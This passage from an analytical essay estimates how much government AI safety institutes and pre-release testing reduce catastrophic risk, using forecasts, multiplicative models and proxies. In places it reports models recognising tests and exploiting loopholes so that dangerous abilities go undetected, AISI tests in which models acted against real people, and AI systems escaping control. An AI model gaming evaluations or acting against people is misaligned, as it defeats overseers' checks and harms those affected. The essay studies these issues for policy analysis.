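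Estimates for a single danger are no easier to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 46 experts on biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives yearly risks from an earlier forecasting tournament about pandemics that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity. Its experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to nearly double after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points, which implies a starting risk of roughly 0.2 per cent.

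One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. The two groups of experts therefore gave similar probabilities to two events, one of which is 800 times larger than the other. Both groups could be right only if most human-caused epidemics would be enormous.

### A model of testing

The fraction of a risk that testing removes can be estimated by multiplying five inputs. Each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

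fraction removed = share of the risk that passes through tested models × chance that testers find a serious flaw × chance that the developer repairs it × chance that nobody else would have found it in time × share of the harm that the repair prevents

All the values below are illustrative. None is a measurement.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that passes through tested models | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
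| Chance that testers find a serious flaw | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the developer repairs it | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chance that nobody else would have found it in time | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of the harm that the repair prevents | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Fraction of the risk removed** | **0.024%** | **1.9%** | **23%** |

The middle column gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1.9 per cent. This is small even though no single input looks pessimistic, because every step loses part of the benefit.

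Converting the fraction into lives also requires a baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk rose from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent, an increase of 0.95 percentage points. If testing removed 1.9 per cent of that increase, and an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, testing would prevent about 18 expected deaths a year worldwide. The low and high columns give 0.2 and about 220 deaths.

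Britain has slightly less than 1 per cent of the world's people. If the deaths were spread across countries in proportion to population, its share of the 18 would be about one death every six or seven years. Deadlier epidemics would raise all of these figures, and the scenario may not come true.

### Narrowing the range

The high result is 972 times the low one. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because the five guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If the inputs were independent, all five would fall in the top tenth of their ranges only once in 100,000 trials.

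A computer can draw a random value for each input, multiply the values together, and repeat this thousands of times. If every value between an input's low and high figures is equally likely, about nine in ten results fall between 0.4 and 7 per cent, and the average is 2.4 per cent. The top of this range is about seventeen times the bottom, down from nearly a thousand times.

This narrower range is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. The inputs may also rise and fall together. For example, an institute with excellent staff would probably find more flaws, and more of them would be flaws that other testers had missed. If the inputs do move together, extreme results are more common than in the simulation.

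The last two inputs have the widest ranges, each varying sixfold. Knowing either one exactly would cut the full span from 972-fold to 162-fold. The chance that nobody else would have found a flaw is easier to study. A developer could give the same version of a model to an institute and a contractor, working separately. If the contractor found 14 of the institute's 20 serious flaws, the institute alone would have found the other 30 per cent, although someone else might still have found those later.

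The share of harm that a repair prevents is the number that most needs evidence, because it depends on what attackers do next. Some open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a patient criminal might wait for an open model that can do the same job. The share could be well below 0.1 for that criminal, but much higher for a novice who gives up at the first refusal.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected a package of measures to cut the yearly epidemic risk in the influenza scenario from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, removing nearly nine-tenths of the risk AI had added. The package combined protection against jailbreaks with closed model weights and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The forecast doesn't show how much the jailbreak protection would achieve alone, and an institute's repairs are only part of that protection.

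### How testing could add to the risk

The five inputs can't produce a negative answer, but testing could. A fuller model subtracts the harm that it causes:

net reduction = fraction removed − false assurance − testing accidents − faster AI development

#### False assurance

People may take fewer precautions with a model because they know government experts have tested it. In the middle case, 60 per cent of the risk involves tested models and testers miss half the serious flaws, so missed flaws account for 30 per cent of the risk. If misplaced trust made that part 6.3 per cent larger, it would cancel the 1.9 per cent reduction in risk.

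In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this problem. The paper is one researcher's assessment of six cases, including AISI, and offers its conclusions as hypotheses.

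There are two good replies. AISI has always refused to certify models as safe, which should limit misplaced trust, though Google still mentioned AISI's testing when parliamentarians criticised the company's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests with uncertain results can also make companies more careful. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

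#### Accidents and faster development

AISI's July 2026 tests, in which models acted against real people, belong in the second term. AISI found no resulting harm, but a fair estimate would include the chance that a similar accident does serious damage, even under AISI's tighter rules.

The third term is the most disputed. NunoSempere suggests that the AI safety community may have done net harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. People from the rationality community, which has long been interested in AI risk, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies' success attracted imitators. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's work, observes that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it.

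NunoSempere also considers some replies. A donor could fund only research that seems unlikely to speed up AI, such as work on understanding how models reach their answers. And AI now gets so much attention that a little more may make no difference, even if the early attention did harm. The second reply is stronger for government institutes than for the early campaigners, because AISI opened a year after ChatGPT came out. An institute could still speed up development by finding ways to improve a model's performance, but companies spend so much on this that its contribution is probably small.

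Another term might cover regulation that ministers postpone because an institute already exists, although there is little evidence that this happened in Britain. Analysts can at least allow for the possibility that the overall effect is harmful. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a model for comparing charitable causes. According to NunoSempere, the model's default project for reducing existential risk costs $8 billion to $20 billion and has some chance of making things worse.

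### Published estimates

#### Why there are so few

In a September 2025 forum post, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had published estimates of how much AI safety charities reduce extinction risk for a given donation. The replies explain why there are so few. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that AI changes too quickly for the long studies that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, can use for health programmes. One study GiveWell relies on took eight years, by her recollection, and an election can greatly reduce the value of an organisation that works with one party.

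Austin, who works at the funding platform Manifund, gave less respectable reasons. He said that AI safety is a close-knit field in which it takes thick skin to publish criticism, and he thought large funders had little incentive to publish their analyses because they would get their money anyway. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy said that Longview did use cost-effectiveness estimates in advising donors, so some relevant numbers may exist in private.

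Evaluators of policy campaigns usually stop at an earlier link, as lgonza and a co-author did when they judged ControlAI by its signatures.

#### The cost of a small reduction

NunoSempere attempted a figure for technical AI safety research, as a benchmark for other grants. The unit is a basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point) of existential risk. The estimate assumes that the whole AI safety community has so far reduced the risk by 0.01 to 2 per cent, and that the community has 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years on average.

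The estimated cost is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, so the high end is about 700 times the low end. Multiplying the extreme inputs directly would give $315,000 to $10.5 billion, a ratio of more than 33,000, so simulation did narrow the answer here.

The average is still misleading. NunoSempere's median is about $27 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion, because the cost is extremely high in a few simulated cases where the community achieved almost nothing. A funder who looked only at the mean would decide very differently from one who looked at the median.

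The most important input, the reduction in risk, is a guess. NunoSempere thought it was more than negligible but definitely below 5 per cent, and chose 2 per cent as a reasonable upper limit. SoGive suspected that the true reduction could be higher. The estimate also concerns researchers rather than governments, so it can't show how much AISI's budget reduces risk.

Some much larger figures measure what a reduction in risk would be worth, not what it costs. NunoSempere cites one from Open Philanthropy that values a reduction of one basis point at $20 billion. Similarly, good headphones may be worth $6,000 to someone who works better with them, but nobody should pay that if a shop sells them for $500.

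#### How much a government should spend

Jones asks how much is worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. This calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on giving great weight to future generations.

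The value of removing the risk is not enough to justify spending, because the spending has to work. In Jones's model, a country should spend something only if, approximately,

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. His main case uses ξ = 0.5, T = 10 and W = 0.6, which multiply to 3, and the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best level would be zero.

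Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. The commenter on the forum post was right to ask how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar, because Jones chose the range for ξ himself and had no data to measure it. In January 2026 he told his business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

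His method is more useful for finding the least an institute must achieve to justify its budget. CAISI costs $10 million a year, about the value that American agencies put on one life, so it would need to prevent one expected American death a year. It could do that by cutting the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 Americans by 0.001 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the costs to companies that take part in tests, and CAISI could still fall short if its net effect were close to zero or negative.

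A break-even calculation is useful for what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. A low break-even point is a reason to fund a small institute while the evidence is poor, but a much weaker reason to spend several per cent of GDP.

### Proxies from other fields

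Other fields that deal with rare disasters also struggle to count the ones they prevented. They often use proxies, which are measurable quantities that should change with the risk.

After the Cold War, the American Nunn-Lugar programme removed weapons in the former Soviet Union and tried to secure the remaining nuclear material. Officials can count weapons and check whether material is missing, although they can't know how many bombs terrorists would otherwise have built. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* presents the programme as an example of how governance can greatly reduce catastrophic risk. It quotes Barack Obama and Joe Biden, two informed politicians who praised the programme's value for national security, but their praise doesn't measure how much the programme reduced risk.

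#### Near misses

Near misses are useful when a disaster requires several safeguards to fail. Suppose a company blocks 98 per cent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Its staff then ban 95 per cent of the people who get past the block, before those people obtain anything useful. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The company may see no successes in a year, but it can learn a lot from how many people got past the block.

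For AI systems that escape human control, the chain is much less well understood. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an observatory run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has documented hundreds of worrying incidents, mostly from conversations that users shared publicly. Nobody has confirmed a real case of the loss of control the paper describes, so it is impossible to calculate how many incidents of worrying behaviour normally precede a disaster. A rising count might also mean that more people are using AI or reporting what it does.

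#### Repair times and exercises

The time between finding a flaw and repairing it is easier to interpret. If criminals would exploit a flaw at a steady rate for 30 days, repairing it after one day prevents about 97 per cent of the harm. The benefit is much smaller if nobody else knows about the flaw, or if the criminals do most of their damage in the first hour. Officials can lower the average repair time by fixing the easiest flaws first or, as the British government did, publicise a figure that covers only one kind of flaw.

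Pandemic planners run exercises in which officials respond to an imaginary outbreak. Governments could run similar exercises in which an AI agent attacks a hospital, and record how long staff take to notice the attack, contact the developer and shut the agent down. In AISI's July incident, which was an unplanned test of this kind, staff took three days to notice the behaviour and under an hour to stop it, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster shutdown. A weakness of exercises is that participants, unlike staff in a real incident, know that something is about to go wrong.

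#### Measuring what novices can do

The best proxy for biological misuse may be a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of this kind in mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Their estimates also moved closer together, but some forecasters may have been following the group, since they had also seen one another's forecasts.

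The forecasters also said that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect an outbreak to be only twice as likely. This conversion from trial results to risk is still a judgement, but other people can examine and dispute it. An institute could extend the method by giving one group of novices a model with its original safeguards and another group the same model with repaired safeguards. The difference between the groups would be some of the first direct evidence for the last input in the testing model.
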